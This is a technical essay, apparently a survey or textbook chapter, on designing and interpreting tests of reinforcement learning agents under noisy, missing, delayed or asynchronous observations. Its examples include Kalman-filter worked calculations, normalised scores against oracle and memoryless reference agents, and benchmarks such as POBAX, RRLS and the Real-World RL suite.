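Flageat and colleagues also measured how much a trained policy's return varies across 256 episodes. On a simulated four-legged robot, half of the returns of a typical policy trained with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, were more than 144 points from the median under observation noise and more than 108 points under action noise. For SAC, another standard algorithm, returns varied less under observation noise (56 points) than under action noise (119 points). A test with one kind of noise is therefore a poor guide to an agent's behavior under the other.

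If velocities are hidden but the position sensor is precise, an agent can calculate velocity almost exactly from two successive positions, so the test requires a memory of only one step. Position noise makes the test much harder. With errors of 1 cm and steps of 0.02 seconds, the error in the velocity calculated from two successive readings has a standard deviation of 0.71 metres per second. Using readings ten steps apart reduces this to 0.07, but gives only the average velocity over the past 0.2 seconds.

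Meng and colleagues (2021) built an agent for such tasks, LSTM-TD3, by adding a recurrent layer with memory to TD3. They compared it with other agents in fully and partially observable tasks and found that memory helped a great deal when observations were missing or noisy. *Missing Velocity in Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adapts their agent and compares it with plain TD3 and with a TD3 that receives several past observations at once. It tests each agent both with the full state and with the velocities removed. This is a good design because an agent with memory might do better even with the full state, so only the additional advantage it gains without velocities is evidence that memory replaces them.

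Covering part of an image hides an object only while the object is behind the cover. Agents can learn to keep it out of the covered area, as they did in STORI's version of Boxing. If the cover moves at random, agents can't rely on any side of the image staying visible.

### Flickering Atari games

Hausknecht and Stone (2015) introduced the best-known test with blank frames in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*. They could not find a game among the 49 commonly used Atari games that was still partially observable to an agent that sees the last four frames, so they blanked the whole screen at each step with probability 0.5.

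Their agent, DRQN, receives one frame at a time and has a recurrent layer in place of one of DQN's ordinary layers. It trains on sequences of ten steps. In Pong, they compared it with a DQN that receives the last ten frames together, so both had access to the same history. The table gives average scores in the normal and flickering games.

| Game | DRQN, normal | DQN, normal | DRQN, flickering | DQN, flickering |
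|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | not listed | not listed | 12.1 | −9.9 |
| Beam Rider | 3,269 | 6,923 | 618 | 1,686 |
| Frostbite | 2,875 | 519 | 414 | 436 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,048 | 2,363 | 1,739 | 1,824 |
| Asteroids | 1,020 | 1,070 | 1,032 | 1,010 |

Of the ten flickering games, DRQN did significantly better than DQN only in Pong and significantly worse only in Beam Rider. Hausknecht and Stone call the Pong result, which is the one people remember, an outlier. The Beam Rider result is weak evidence about the effect of flickering, because DRQN also did worse in the normal game, scoring less than half as much as DQN. In Asteroids, blanking half of the screens made no measurable difference to either agent.

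The test also needs less memory than it seems to. At least two of the last ten frames are visible 98.9 per cent of the time, and two frames are enough to calculate the ball's velocity if it hasn't bounced in between. DQN must therefore have scored poorly in Pong because it didn't learn how to use the frames it had, not because it lacked information. With a stack of four frames, at least two are visible only 69 per cent of the time, so an experimenter who gives one agent four frames and the other a recurrent memory is comparing agents with unequal access to past frames.

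### The Kalman filter in one dimension

How much an agent should trust a new observation depends on how long it has gone without one. For example, the motorised cart from the earlier sections moves at each step by the command u plus motor noise with variance 0.09 (standard deviation 0.3). A camera measures its position with error variance 0.04.

The Kalman filter calculates the exact belief for linear systems with Gaussian noise. This belief is always a normal distribution, so the filter only has to keep a mean m and a variance v. It first predicts the new position:

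m⁻ = m + u, v⁻ = v + 0.09

The minus sign marks values from before the new reading, and v⁻ is called the prior variance. When the reading y arrives, the filter corrects the prediction:

K = v⁻ / (v⁻ + 0.04)

m = m⁻ + K·(y − m⁻), v = (1 − K)·v⁻

The gain K is the fraction of the gap between prediction and reading that the filter closes. K is higher when the prediction is more uncertain and lower when the camera is noisier. The corrected variance v is called the posterior variance.

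If a reading arrives at every step, the gain and variances soon become constant. The prior variance is 0.12, so the gain is 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75 and the posterior variance is 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.03. The next step adds 0.09 and brings the prior variance back to 0.12.

If only every eighth reading arrives, the filter predicts without correcting in between, and the variance grows by 8 × 0.09 = 0.72 from one reading to the next. The prior variance just before a reading settles at 0.758, the gain at 0.95 and the posterior variance at 0.038. Because the state drifts so much between readings, the agent should rely almost entirely on the camera when a reading arrives.

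### Why a large belief error may hardly change the score

An agent that learned with a reading at every step might keep its gain of 0.75 when readings become rare. It then gives its outdated prediction too much weight. The variance of its actual error just after a reading is

0.25² × 0.792 + 0.75² × 0.04 = 0.072

where 0.792 is the variance of its error just before the reading. This is almost twice the 0.038 that the correct gain would achieve. The agent is also overconfident, because a filter that still assumes regular readings reports a variance of 0.03.

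| Steps since the last reading | Error variance with gain 0.95 | Error variance with gain 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.038 | 0.072 |
| 1 | 0.128 | 0.162 |
| 4 | 0.398 | 0.432 |
| 7 | 0.668 | 0.702 |
| Average over the cycle | 0.353 | 0.387 |

The difference between the columns is 0.034 in every row, but the drift soon becomes much larger. On average, drift since the last reading accounts for 0.315 of the error variance, which no agent can avoid without another sensor. Over the whole cycle, the agent with the wrong gain is only 10 per cent worse on average.

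The score changes even less. In the cart task with a cost of x² + u² per step, an agent that sees the state perfectly has an average cost of 0.146, all of it due to motor noise. If the agent's estimate is off by e, its command is off by 0.618e, which adds 2.618 × (0.618e)² = e² to the cost. The average cost is therefore 0.146 plus the average error variance, or 0.499 with the correct gain and 0.533 with the wrong one. A belief error that nearly doubles the variance after each reading raises the cost by only 7 per cent, which the variation between training runs could easily hide.

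Longer gaps make the wrong gain only slightly easier to detect. When the agent gets only every sixteenth reading, keeping the gain at 0.75 raises the cost by 9 per cent instead of 7. A less precise camera makes the test much more sensitive. If the camera's error variance is 1 instead of 0.04, the correct gain is 0.26 when the agent gets a reading at every step and 0.56 when it gets only every eighth reading. An agent that keeps the gain at 0.26 in the second case has a 46 per cent higher cost. A tester who can access the agent's estimate can also measure the estimate's error in the first step after each gap, where the difference is largest.

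### What to put in the gap

When a reading is missing, the simulator still has to pass something to the agent's network, which takes an input of fixed size. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) adds two kinds of sensor fault to tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. A stuck sensor repeats its last value, and a dropped sensor sends a default value. The tester sets how likely each fault is and how long it lasts. Both faults clearly lowered the scores of two strong learning algorithms.

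The two faults mislead an agent in different ways if it doesn't notice them. Suppose the cart is 2 units from its target when the camera fails. The agent uses the filter with a gain of 0.75 and always commands −0.618 times its estimate. The table shows the cart's true position when there is no motor noise.

| Steps since the last real reading | Agent skips the correction | Agent takes a placeholder of 0 as a reading | Agent takes the repeated 2 as a reading |
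|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.65 | −0.28 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.63 | −1.31 |

With the placeholder, the agent stops short because 0 is also the target. The repeated value makes it overshoot, since it is still responding to a position it left long ago. A placeholder outside the normal range of readings would be easier for a network to distinguish from a real reading.

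A validity flag for each observation channel removes the ambiguity. Whether to supply flags depends on the hardware the test imitates. A camera driver can usually detect when no frame has arrived, but a jammed pressure sensor may keep sending plausible numbers. Without a flag, the agent also has to detect the fault, which is a different skill from coping with a known gap.

But leaving out the flag doesn't necessarily hide the gap. A noisy sensor almost never returns exactly the same number twice, so an agent with memory can recognise a repeated value. Even an agent without memory can recognise a black screen. To test fault detection properly, the simulator should add fresh noise to the repeated value.

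Some agents do well during gaps in observation because they keep following a plan they have already made. *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) tested robot-arm policies on ten difficult manipulation tasks, withholding each observation with a fixed probability. The paper's own agent plans the whole episode at the start and refines the plan whenever it receives an observation. It succeeded in 48 per cent of attempts on the hard tasks and 57 per cent on the very hard ones, well ahead of policies that plan only a few steps at a time. According to the paper, those policies failed because the missing frames left them with a motionless scene unlike anything in their training data. The paper's agent could continue with a plan that still worked, as a memorised sequence would in a deterministic game. Neither explanation involves an agent's beliefs about what it can't see. Randomly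 pushing the objects during the gaps would show whether the long plan was enough.

### Gaps that cluster or carry information

The fraction of observations that are missing does not determine how long the gaps last. If each reading disappears independently with probability 0.5, gaps last 2 steps on average, and only 0.8 per cent of them last 8 steps or more. Suppose instead that a loose cable makes the sensor alternate between working and failing, with each period lasting 8 steps on average and the same chance of switching at every step. Half of the readings are still missing, but 39 per cent of the gaps now last at least 8 steps. The average age of the latest reading rises from 1 step to 4, so the variance of the cart's drift since that reading rises from 0.09 to 0.36 on average.

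Even without clusters, irregular gaps harm an agent more than regular ones. If the agent receives every eighth reading, its latest reading is 3.5 steps old on average. If each reading instead arrives independently with probability one eighth, the average is 7 steps. *MEMBOT* (2025), which presents a robot agent for intermittent sensing, notes that most earlier work does not model outages that are correlated over time. Testers who want to imitate real faults should therefore report the distribution of gap lengths as well as the share of missing readings.

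The gaps may also depend on the state. *Missingness-MDPs* (Wendland, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) applies a classification from statistics to partially observable control. Readings are missing completely at random if the probability of a gap is the same in every state. They are missing at random if this probability depends only on values the agent still observes, and missing not at random if it depends on values the agent cannot see.

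In the first two cases, an agent can update its belief without knowing how likely gaps are. The probability of the gap is the same for all states that fit the observation, so it cancels when the agent rescales its belief to add up to 1. The agent does need this probability to plan, because it determines how much the agent can expect to see later.

If readings are missing not at random, a missing reading can give the agent information about the hidden state. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be slow or fast, and the camera loses a slow ball in 50 per cent of frames and a fast one in 90 per cent. An empty frame then raises the probability that the ball is fast from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.5 + 0.9), or about 64 per cent. A tester who blanks frames whenever the ball is fast therefore unintentionally gives the agent a rough indication of its speed.

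Wendland and colleagues also developed methods that learn the gap probabilities from recorded data and then use them to plan. In simulations of a hospital patient and of a predator chasing its prey, these methods approached the best policy when they assumed the right type of gap. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, did much worse, with or without memory, although it had learned the best policy when nothing was missing. The comparison favours the planning methods because they received the task's true transition probabilities, while PPO had to learn from simulated experience.

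Hiding observations at random can also miss the moments when they matter most, so an agent that copes with random gaps may still fail when a gap is badly timed. In *Admissable*, Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026) trained agents against an adversary that chooses which features to hide to do the most damage. On three simulated robots, these agents withstood such attacks better than agents trained with features missing uniformly at random.

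### Delayed observations

The simulator keeps observations in a buffer to delay them by a fixed number of steps. The agent then knows exactly where the cart was that many steps ago and has to add the effect of its commands since, but it doesn't know the motor noise in those steps. If the camera measures every step but each reading arrives d steps late, the error variance is 0.03 + 0.09d. A delay of 4 steps gives 0.39, which is more than the 0.353 from readings that arrive without delay but only every eighth step.

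*Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (2025) uses fixed delays of 4, 8 and 16 steps on simulated walking robots, for which the cart formula would give 0.39, 0.75 and 1.47. Its agent acts on a prediction of the current state instead of the delayed observation. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, delaying observations lowered scores about as much as delaying actions, while agents tolerated much longer reward delays.

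If delays vary at random, readings can arrive in the wrong order. In a fully observable task, the agent can ignore a late reading because a newer one contains everything it needs. When the state is partly hidden, the late reading may still be valuable. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the hidden state is whether a count of random events is odd or even. If the reading of one event is missing, the agent can only guess, however many later events it observes. When the missing reading arrives, the agent can work out the answer, but only if it has kept the readings that came after it.

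Their agent therefore stores its belief from just before the first missing reading, along with everything that has arrived since. When a late reading arrives, the agent returns to that point and recalculates its belief up to the present. At each step, it corrects its prediction if it has that step's reading and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Karamzade and colleagues added this procedure to Dreamer, and the resulting agent outperformed agents designed for delays in fully observable tasks. An agent trained with a wide range of delays also did better when test delays were shorter, and lost little performance when they were longer.

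### Sensors that run at different rates

Most robots have fast and slow sensors. The robot arm in *DAM-VLA* (2026) records camera images 25 times per second and joint readings 100 times per second, and force readings reach its buffer 200 times per second, or eight times for every image. Combining readings from such sensors is called fusion, and whether a test requires it depends on what the fast sensor measures.

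Suppose the cart's camera still works only at every eighth step, and the tester adds a sensor that works at every step. In one version, the new sensor measures the cart's position with an error variance of 0.36, nine times the camera's. In the other, it measures how far the cart has just moved, with an error variance of 0.01. The table gives the average error variance of the best possible filter.

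| Sensors in use | Fast sensor measures position | Fast sensor measures movement |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.353 | 0.353 |
| Fast sensor only | 0.141 | grows without limit |
| Both | 0.117 | 0.060 |

In the first version, an agent that ignores the camera has a cost only 9 per cent above the minimum, so a good score is weak evidence of fusion. In the second version, small errors in the measured movements add up, and the variance of the accumulated error reaches 9 after 1,000 steps without the camera. The agent needs the fast sensor between images, and it needs the camera to remove the accumulated error. It should also give the camera less weight than in the first version, with a gain of 0.72 instead of 0.95, because its own prediction is better. The camera is even more necessary in the cup task, since only the images show the ball.

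A simpler experiment is to slow down a sensor after training the agent. In *Experimental investigation of pose informed reinforcement learning for skid-steered visual navigation* (2025), a wheeled robot that had learned to follow a track using 20 images per second was tested with only 4, 2 or 1. Its performance fell, but not in proportion to the image rate. The paper suggests that the robot turned too little at the first bend and carried this error through the rest of the track. *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control* (2025) instead trains one world model at many observation rates so that it can handle changes in the rate.

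*World Models Under Asynchronous Sensor Observations* (Anand, Anand and Vishe, 2026) is the most thorough recent study of mixed sensor rates. It used three simulated walking robots whose sensors refreshed every 1, 5 or 10 steps and repeated the last value in between. The slowest channels were the body's velocity and rotation speed. The refresh schedule was either regular or irregular, and the irregular intervals varied by up to 10 or up to 50 per cent from normal.

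The study trained three versions of a transformer to predict the next observation. The first received only the latest values, the second also received the age of each value, and the third received both of these and the time until the next refresh. The second version received zeros in place of the refresh times so that its network was the same size as the third. The study measured how much better each version predicted the slow channels 50 steps ahead than a rule that repeats the last value.

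Knowing when the next refresh would come made no difference. When real readings continued to arrive during the prediction, this knowledge changed the score by −0.0005 ± 0.0066, on a scale where 1 means a perfect prediction. This is expected in theory, because the timing of a measurement doesn't affect where a robot goes. Anand and colleagues conclude that the age of a value is useful, but their prediction results don't clearly support this. In the same test, the version with ages scored lower than the version without them in seven of nine conditions. The model had access to the last 32 steps, so it may have been able to infer the age from when a value last changed.

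A null result like this could also mean that the test is too insensitive to detect an effect. So Anand and colleagues built a simple system in which a new motor command takes effect only when a sensor refreshes. They compared two simulated worlds with the same starting state and commands. The next refresh came at step 37 in one and at step 44 in the other, which made the true velocities differ by up to 9.14. With an irregular schedule, the model given the refresh times predicted a difference of 7.31, compared with 3.02 for the model given only the ages. When commands took effect immediately, the two worlds were identical, and no model predicted a difference above 0.48. The design is worth copying because it changes only one fact and checks whether the prediction changes by the right amount.

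Their planning experiment is much less informative, because the learned models were too poor for the sensor schedule to matter much. Planners using these models earned at most 168 points on HalfCheetah and 216 on Walker2d, while the same planner with the true dynamics earned 936 and 769. They came close only on Ant, with up to 409 points against 440.

### Information that leaks

A modification can fail because the agent gets the hidden information another way. The best-known example is stacked frames that reveal velocities, but the reward can also reveal hidden information. Some agents receive their last reward as an input. If the reward rises as a ball gets closer to the cup, the agent can infer something about the ball even when the image is missing. Ending an episode as soon as the ball falls also gives the agent information, but too late to use in that episode.

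Leaks in training are harder to notice, because the finished agent receives only what it should. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward, and use it only during training. In *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026), the policy receives camera images and the robot's own joint readings, while the critic also receives the exact positions of objects, the contact forces and the shape of the terrain. This is a sensible way to train a robot in simulation, but if only one agent in a comparison has such a critic, a difference in score may come from the critic's extra information rather than from how the agents handle missing observations.

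World models raise the same issue through their training loss, which usually rewards the model for reconstructing each image. If the program hides an image from the agent but keeps it as a reconstruction target, the model learns what happens during gaps from images that a real robot would never have recorded. Becker and Neumann therefore exclude missing images from the loss. Karamzade and colleagues can legitimately train their world model on complete sequences, because delayed observations eventually arrive. Their program also stores each delay, so that it can train the policy on beliefs calculated only from the observations that had arrived at the time.

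A tester can check for such leaks by replacing every withheld value in the stored data with random numbers and repeating a short training run with the same random seed. If no part of the training uses the withheld values, the two runs will be identical.

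## Reference agents, and noise in training versus testing

When noise or missing observations lower an agent's score, part of the loss is usually unavoidable, since no agent can counteract a gust of wind before it arrives. Testers run reference agents in the same modified task to find out how much of the loss the agent could have avoided.

### The normalised score

An oracle agent receives the true state, or the exact belief, and its score serves as a ceiling. A memoryless agent acts on the current observation alone, and its score serves as a floor. The normalised score places an agent between them:

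normalised score = (agent − memoryless) / (oracle − memoryless)

An agent that does no better than the memoryless one scores 0, and an agent that matches the oracle scores 1. Luis and colleagues, for example, ran both reference agents in their noisy control tasks.

Suppose a tester adds motor noise to a task and removes some camera frames. The oracle then scores 700 and the memoryless agent 500.

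| Agent | Standard task | Modified task | Raw drop | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 | 650 | 300 | 0.75 |
| B | 800 | 550 | 250 | 0.25 |

In the modified task, agent A scores 50 points below the oracle and agent B scores 150 below it. Comparing raw drops would favour B, because A loses more points. But A had to lose at least 250 of its 300 points, since even the oracle reaches only 700 in the modified task.

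Within one task, normalised scores rank agents in the same order as raw scores. Normalising helps compare results across tasks or noise levels, where the ceiling and floor differ. It becomes unreliable when the ceiling and floor are close together. A 15-point error in an agent's average changes its normalised score by 0.075 if the ceiling and floor are 200 points apart, and by 0.75 if they are 20 points apart.

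If A and B use different learning algorithms, B may just be a weaker learner, so each agent needs references trained with its own algorithm. Suppose B's algorithm reaches only 560 with the full state and 400 without memory. On that scale B scores 0.94, so its memory recovers nearly all the performance lost when information is hidden. A is still the better agent for this task, but B's weakness is not its memory.

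### True state or exact belief

A normalised score can depend heavily on what the oracle observes. In the earlier cart example, where the camera works only every eighth step, an agent that always sees the true position has an average cost of 0.146, compared with 0.499 for the best agent that relies on the camera.

A memoryless agent with a validity flag can push the cart towards the target when a reading arrives and do nothing otherwise. Suppose it commands −k times the reading. The variance of the cart's position when a reading arrives is then

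V = (0.72 + 0.04k²) / (2k − k²)

and the average cost per step is (8V − 2.52 + k²(V + 0.04)) / 8. The cost is lowest at about k = 0.85, where it is 0.524. Memory can therefore reduce the cost by only 5 per cent, because most of the error comes from motor noise since the last reading, which no memory can reveal. The filter that keeps its outdated gain of 0.75 does worse than this agent with no memory at all.

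| Agent | Average cost | Score with a true-state oracle | Score with an exact-belief oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 0.524 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter with the outdated gain | 0.533 | −0.02 | −0.4 |
| Filter with the correct gain | 0.499 | 0.07 | 1 |

When scores are measured against a true-state oracle, an agent that does everything right scores 0.07 and appears to have failed. An exact-belief oracle is a better reference when the tester can calculate the belief, as in small or linear tasks. In larger tasks, a true-state oracle is often the only option, and the best achievable score may be far below 1.

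### Selecting tasks in which memory helps

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* presents POBAX, a benchmark built around the performance gap between reference agents. It calls a task memory-improvable if agents with more information about the state outperform agents with less, other factors being roughly equal. If there is no such gap, either the hidden information hardly matters or something else is limiting the agents' performance.

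One POBAX task is a version of the game Battleship. The agent fires at a 10 × 10 grid to sink four ships and learns only whether its last shot hit. A second agent could also see a grid of all its previous hits and misses, which the paper calls perfect memory, and a third could see the ships themselves. An agent with a good memory can match the second but usually not the third, so POBAX uses the calculated average score of an optimal belief policy as the ceiling for this task.

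In the cart task, for example, the true-state oracle scores far above the memoryless agent, so the task seems to meet the definition, yet memory adds only 5 per cent. POBAX gives further evidence that memory helps in its own tasks. It tested three agents with memory. Two use the learning algorithm PPO with a recurrent network, and one of these adds a training term called λ-discrepancy. The third uses PPO with a transformer. In 30 runs per task, all three scored above the memoryless agent and below the ceiling.

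In T-Maze, the simplest task, both reference scores can be calculated by hand. At the start of a corridor, the agent sees a signal that tells it which way to turn at the far end. The correct turn earns 4 points and the wrong one loses 0.1. Ignoring the discount factor, the oracle earns 4 and a memoryless agent, which has to guess, averages 1.95. An agent that turns correctly in 90 per cent of episodes averages 3.59, which gives a normalised score of 0.8. The score is below 0.9 because guessing is right half the time.

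The team chose tasks to cover most of its eight categories of partial observability. It left unknown opponents to existing multi-agent benchmarks, and excluded tasks that test only the length of memory, such as reciting a shuffled deck of cards backwards. The team also warns that adding Gaussian noise to observations may be a poor test, because memoryless agents already do well in noisy versions of simple tasks such as cart-pole. RockSample, in which a rover must collect good rocks and avoid bad ones, does include sensor noise. The sensor is always right about a rock at the rover's own position, but only 75 per cent reliable at the greatest possible distance.

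When a task had no suitable gap, the team sometimes created one. The survival game Crafter already hides much of its world, so the team also hid the player's inventory and used the score of a transformer agent that can see the inventory as the ceiling. The team left out the largest of three mazes because it was too difficult for the agents to learn.

POBAX's main recommendation is to fix general settings for each task, such as network width and the number of simulator copies run in parallel, and use them for every agent. Both of these settings affected scores in its experiments. Testers should still tune settings such as the learning rate separately for each agent. POBAX tuned with 3 to 10 runs per setting, then ran the best settings 30 times. In several tasks, however, it tried 54 combinations for the λ-discrepancy agent and only 24 for the others, which gave it more chances to find a good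 setting for that agent.

Tuning can change whether memory appears to help. Results from an earlier benchmark, POPGym, implied that memory does not help in games such as Battleship. POBAX found that memory does help, and attributes the difference to settings that earlier studies had not tuned.

### When the oracle fails

Extra information cannot make the best possible policy worse, but an oracle trained on the full state may not find that policy. The POBAX paper compared two agents on simulated robots. One had no memory and received the full state, while the other had a recurrent network and received only positions or only velocities. The agent with less information won more often than not, including on the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker with velocities hidden.

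A weak oracle can push normalised scores above 1. If the oracle reaches 600, the memoryless agent 400 and the tested agent 650, the normalised score is 1.25. This means that the oracle learned badly, not that the tested agent handles uncertainty better than perfectly. Scores below 1 in the same task are therefore also too high.

Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) had the same problem in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*. Their recurrent agents often beat oracles that received the hidden state. They trained most of these oracles with settings chosen for the recurrent agents, and expect the oracles would come out ahead if tuned separately. The problem doesn't show on their scale because it sets 1 to the best score of any method, including the tested agent, so no agent can exceed 1, however poor the oracle is.

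One remedy is to give the oracle, the better-informed reference agent, the same kind of network as the tested agent. The POBAX paper used a recurrent network for its oracle in RockSample and in two robot tasks with positions hidden, because the oracle learned better with one. But the memoryless agent still had an ordinary network, so part of the gap between the two agents' scores may come from the difference in networks rather than the difference in information. A tester could check this by adding a recurrent agent and erasing its memory at every step.

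### Weak baselines

An agent can also look good because it is compared with weak agents. New methods for partial observability are often compared with a recurrent model-free agent, which combines a standard learning algorithm with a recurrent network and has no world model. Many papers reported that such agents do badly. Ni and colleagues suspected that the implementations were poor, so they carefully tuned their own and tested it on 21 tasks from papers that had proposed specialised methods. It did at least as well as the specialised methods on 18 of them.

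VRM, one of the specialised methods, learns a model of the environment for robot tasks in which positions or velocities are hidden. The recurrent agent beat VRM in at least six of eight such tasks. Ni and colleagues also changed one design choice at a time, and the table lists some of the largest effects.

| Change | Task | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm SAC instead of TD3 | Ant, velocities hidden | 311 | 2,124 |
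| Training on sequences of 5 steps instead of 64 | Walker, positions hidden | 121 | 264 |
| Past rewards added to the inputs | Walker, velocities hidden | 982 | 1,345 |

Replacing the learning algorithm multiplied the score by almost seven without giving the agent any new information. Past rewards, however, leak information about the robot's hidden speed.

Ni and colleagues' comparison somewhat favours their own agent. For each group of tasks, they selected the version with the best final scores on those same tasks, and they ran each version only four times. Their agent was also about 17 times slower than one rival for the same number of simulated steps. Given these limits, the results don't show that specialised methods are useless, but they do show that beating a recurrent baseline means little unless that baseline received comparable tuning. The same applies when a world model that represents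 uncertainty beats one that does not.

### Four combinations of training and testing

The tester also has to decide whether to apply the modification during training, testing or both. The example scores in the table are for one learning algorithm.

| Noise in training | Noise in the test | What the score measures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Ordinary skill | 800 |
| No | Yes | Response to an unfamiliar disturbance | 500 |
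| Yes | Yes | Ability to learn and act in a random task | 700 |
| Yes | No | Effect of the noise on learning | 850 |

In this example, unfamiliar noise lowers the score by 300 points, and training with noise recovers 200 of them. But the agent that trained with noise also scores 50 points higher in the calm test, so some of the recovered points may come from better learning in general rather than from coping with noise.

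Adding noise only during testing changes the distribution of situations the agent meets, so the test mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. In the earlier example, the motor becomes less reliable the harder it works. An agent trained with a perfect motor will push too hard in a noisy test, but this does not show whether the agent would have learned to push more gently if it had trained on noisy data.

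The problem is worse with missing observations. If no readings were missing during training, the validity flag never changed, so the network could not learn what it means. If the network then fails the test, it does so because the input is new to it, regardless of how well it can maintain a belief.

Ni and colleagues trained agents on simulated robots whose density, friction and motor power varied between episodes, then tested them inside and outside the training range. Outside that range, the success rate fell from 99 to 66 per cent on HalfCheetah and from 76 to 30 per cent on the one-legged Hopper. In the unfamiliar Hopper tests, an oracle that received the hidden values did about as well as the recurrent agent. The drop therefore probably happened because neither agent had learned how to control robots of that kind, rather than because the recurrent agent failed to infer the hidden values.

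In the Go-Explore tests described earlier, adding sticky actions to the imitation phase recovered only some of the points that the networks lost without such training. The remaining loss may be unavoidable, or the agent may have learned poorly under noise. Distinguishing these explanations requires a reference agent in the same game.

To test how an agent handles aleatoric uncertainty, researchers should add noise in both training and testing, and train the agent until it stops improving. Adding noise only in testing is suitable for studying how an agent copes with a surprise. The reference agents should train under the same conditions as the tested agent. If only the oracle has trained with noise, the normalised score combines the effect of missing information with the effect of the tested agent's unfamiliarity with noise.

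### Noise as a training aid

Training with noise can raise scores for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. It can take an agent to states it would not have explored, as Rajan and colleagues suggested for A3C. It can also act as regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Suppose a model predicts y from an input x by calculating ax, and the tester adds noise with variance σ² to the input. The expected squared error is

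(ax − y)² + a²σ²

The second term penalises a large weight a, so the model learns to respond less sharply to small differences in its input. Noise can also raise scores during testing, as it did for some agents in STORI's modified Atari games.

*Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning* studied noise only as a training aid. During training, it added noise to observations or rewards, or ended episodes early, but it tested every agent without noise. It did not study action noise. It used the algorithms PPO, SAC and TD3 on five simulated robots, with 15 kinds of noise at six frequencies each. The table shows the best of these 90 settings in four cases.

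| Algorithm and task | Score without training noise | Best score with training noise | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Walker | 1,806 | 3,425 | 90% |
| SAC, Humanoid | 4,072 | 5,464 | 34% |
| SAC, Hopper | 2,928 | 3,597 | 23% |
| TD3, HalfCheetah | 10,124 | 10,207 | 1% |

These improvements are hard to interpret because they come from the best of 90 settings. For SAC on Hopper, the five runs without noise had a standard deviation of 957, so the standard error of their average was 428. If none of the 90 settings had any effect and their averages varied by this amount, the best would typically be about 2.5 standard errors, or more than 1,000 points, above the true average, which is larger than the reported improvement of 669 points. The result for PPO on Walker is harder to attribute to chance, because the same calculation gives about 950 points and the improvement was 1,619.

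The paper also looked for settings that helped in most tasks. The best setting for SAC added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the reward in 5 per cent of steps. It raised scores on all five robots, by an average of 16 per cent. But the reward on HalfCheetah averages roughly 10 per step, so this noise changed it by about a hundredth of a per cent, which can hardly have improved exploration. On Hopper, the same noise beat the baseline at only one of the six frequencies. Much of the apparent benefit may come from baseline scores that were low by chance, since there were only five runs per task.

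The harm from strong noise is much clearer. Training with observation noise of standard deviation 1 at every step lowered noise-free scores by an average of 55 per cent for PPO, 92 per cent for TD3 and 97 per cent for SAC. Even when this noise affected only 1 per cent of steps, TD3's score fell by 33 per cent. A low score after noisy training may therefore mean that the agent never learned the basic task, which a test without noise will show.

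### Random and worst-case disturbances

Some tests replace the random noise described so far with an adversary that chooses the most harmful disturbance within set limits. Suppose a disturbance can change a cart's velocity by 0.3 in either direction at each of 100 steps. If the directions are random and independent, the total change has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √100 = 3. An adversary that always pushes the same way produces a total change of 30.

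An agent that faces random noise should maximise its average return, which depends on how likely each disturbance is. If an adversary chooses the disturbances, the agent should instead maximise its lowest return, which depends only on which disturbances are possible. Success against an adversary is therefore no evidence that an agent estimates probabilities well. Good average scores are also poor evidence of worst-case safety. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested agents by altering their actions, and an agent without special protection had a good average return but an extreme drop in its worst-case return.

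Three software suites let testers create such disturbances without writing their own.

| Suite | Tasks | What the tester can change | How the disturbance works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-World RL suite | Tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite | Delays, sensor faults, the robot's dynamics | Adjustable in strength, alone or in combination |
| RRLS | Six simulated robots | Masses and friction, or forces on body parts | A grid of fixed settings, random settings or an adversary |
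| Robust-Gymnasium | More than sixty | Observations, rewards, actions, the robot and its surroundings | Random or adversarial, at every step, once per episode or at other intervals |

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* introduced the Real-World RL suite. The researchers trained and tested agents under the same conditions, because a real machine usually has no separate version for training. Each result is the average of the last 100 training episodes. When the researchers combined several mild problems in one task, two strong learning algorithms quickly failed. A combined test resembles real conditions, but a low score doesn't show which problem caused the failure.

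*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) compares five training methods on five robots, varying three masses or friction values at a time and keeping each combination fixed throughout an episode. It scales scores so that TD3, trained only on the standard robot, gets 0 and M2TD3, trained against unfavourable settings, gets 1.

| Method | Training conditions | Worst-case score | Average score |
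|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Standard robot only | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | Random settings in each episode | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| M2TD3 | Settings chosen to lower the return | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | An adversary that pushes the robot | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | An adversary that alters the actions | −0.58 | −0.58 |

M2TD3 had the best worst-case score, and domain randomisation had the best average. RARL scored higher than plain TD3 in the worst case but lower on average. Runs varied so much that many of these differences are uncertain, as Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge. The worst-case score is also usually too low, because it is the lowest of many noisy averages. If an agent's true return is 1,000 at each of 1,000 settings and each measured average has a standard error of 50, the lowest measurement will be about 840. The error is larger for agents with more variable returns. Running the apparent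 worst setting again with new episodes would correct it.

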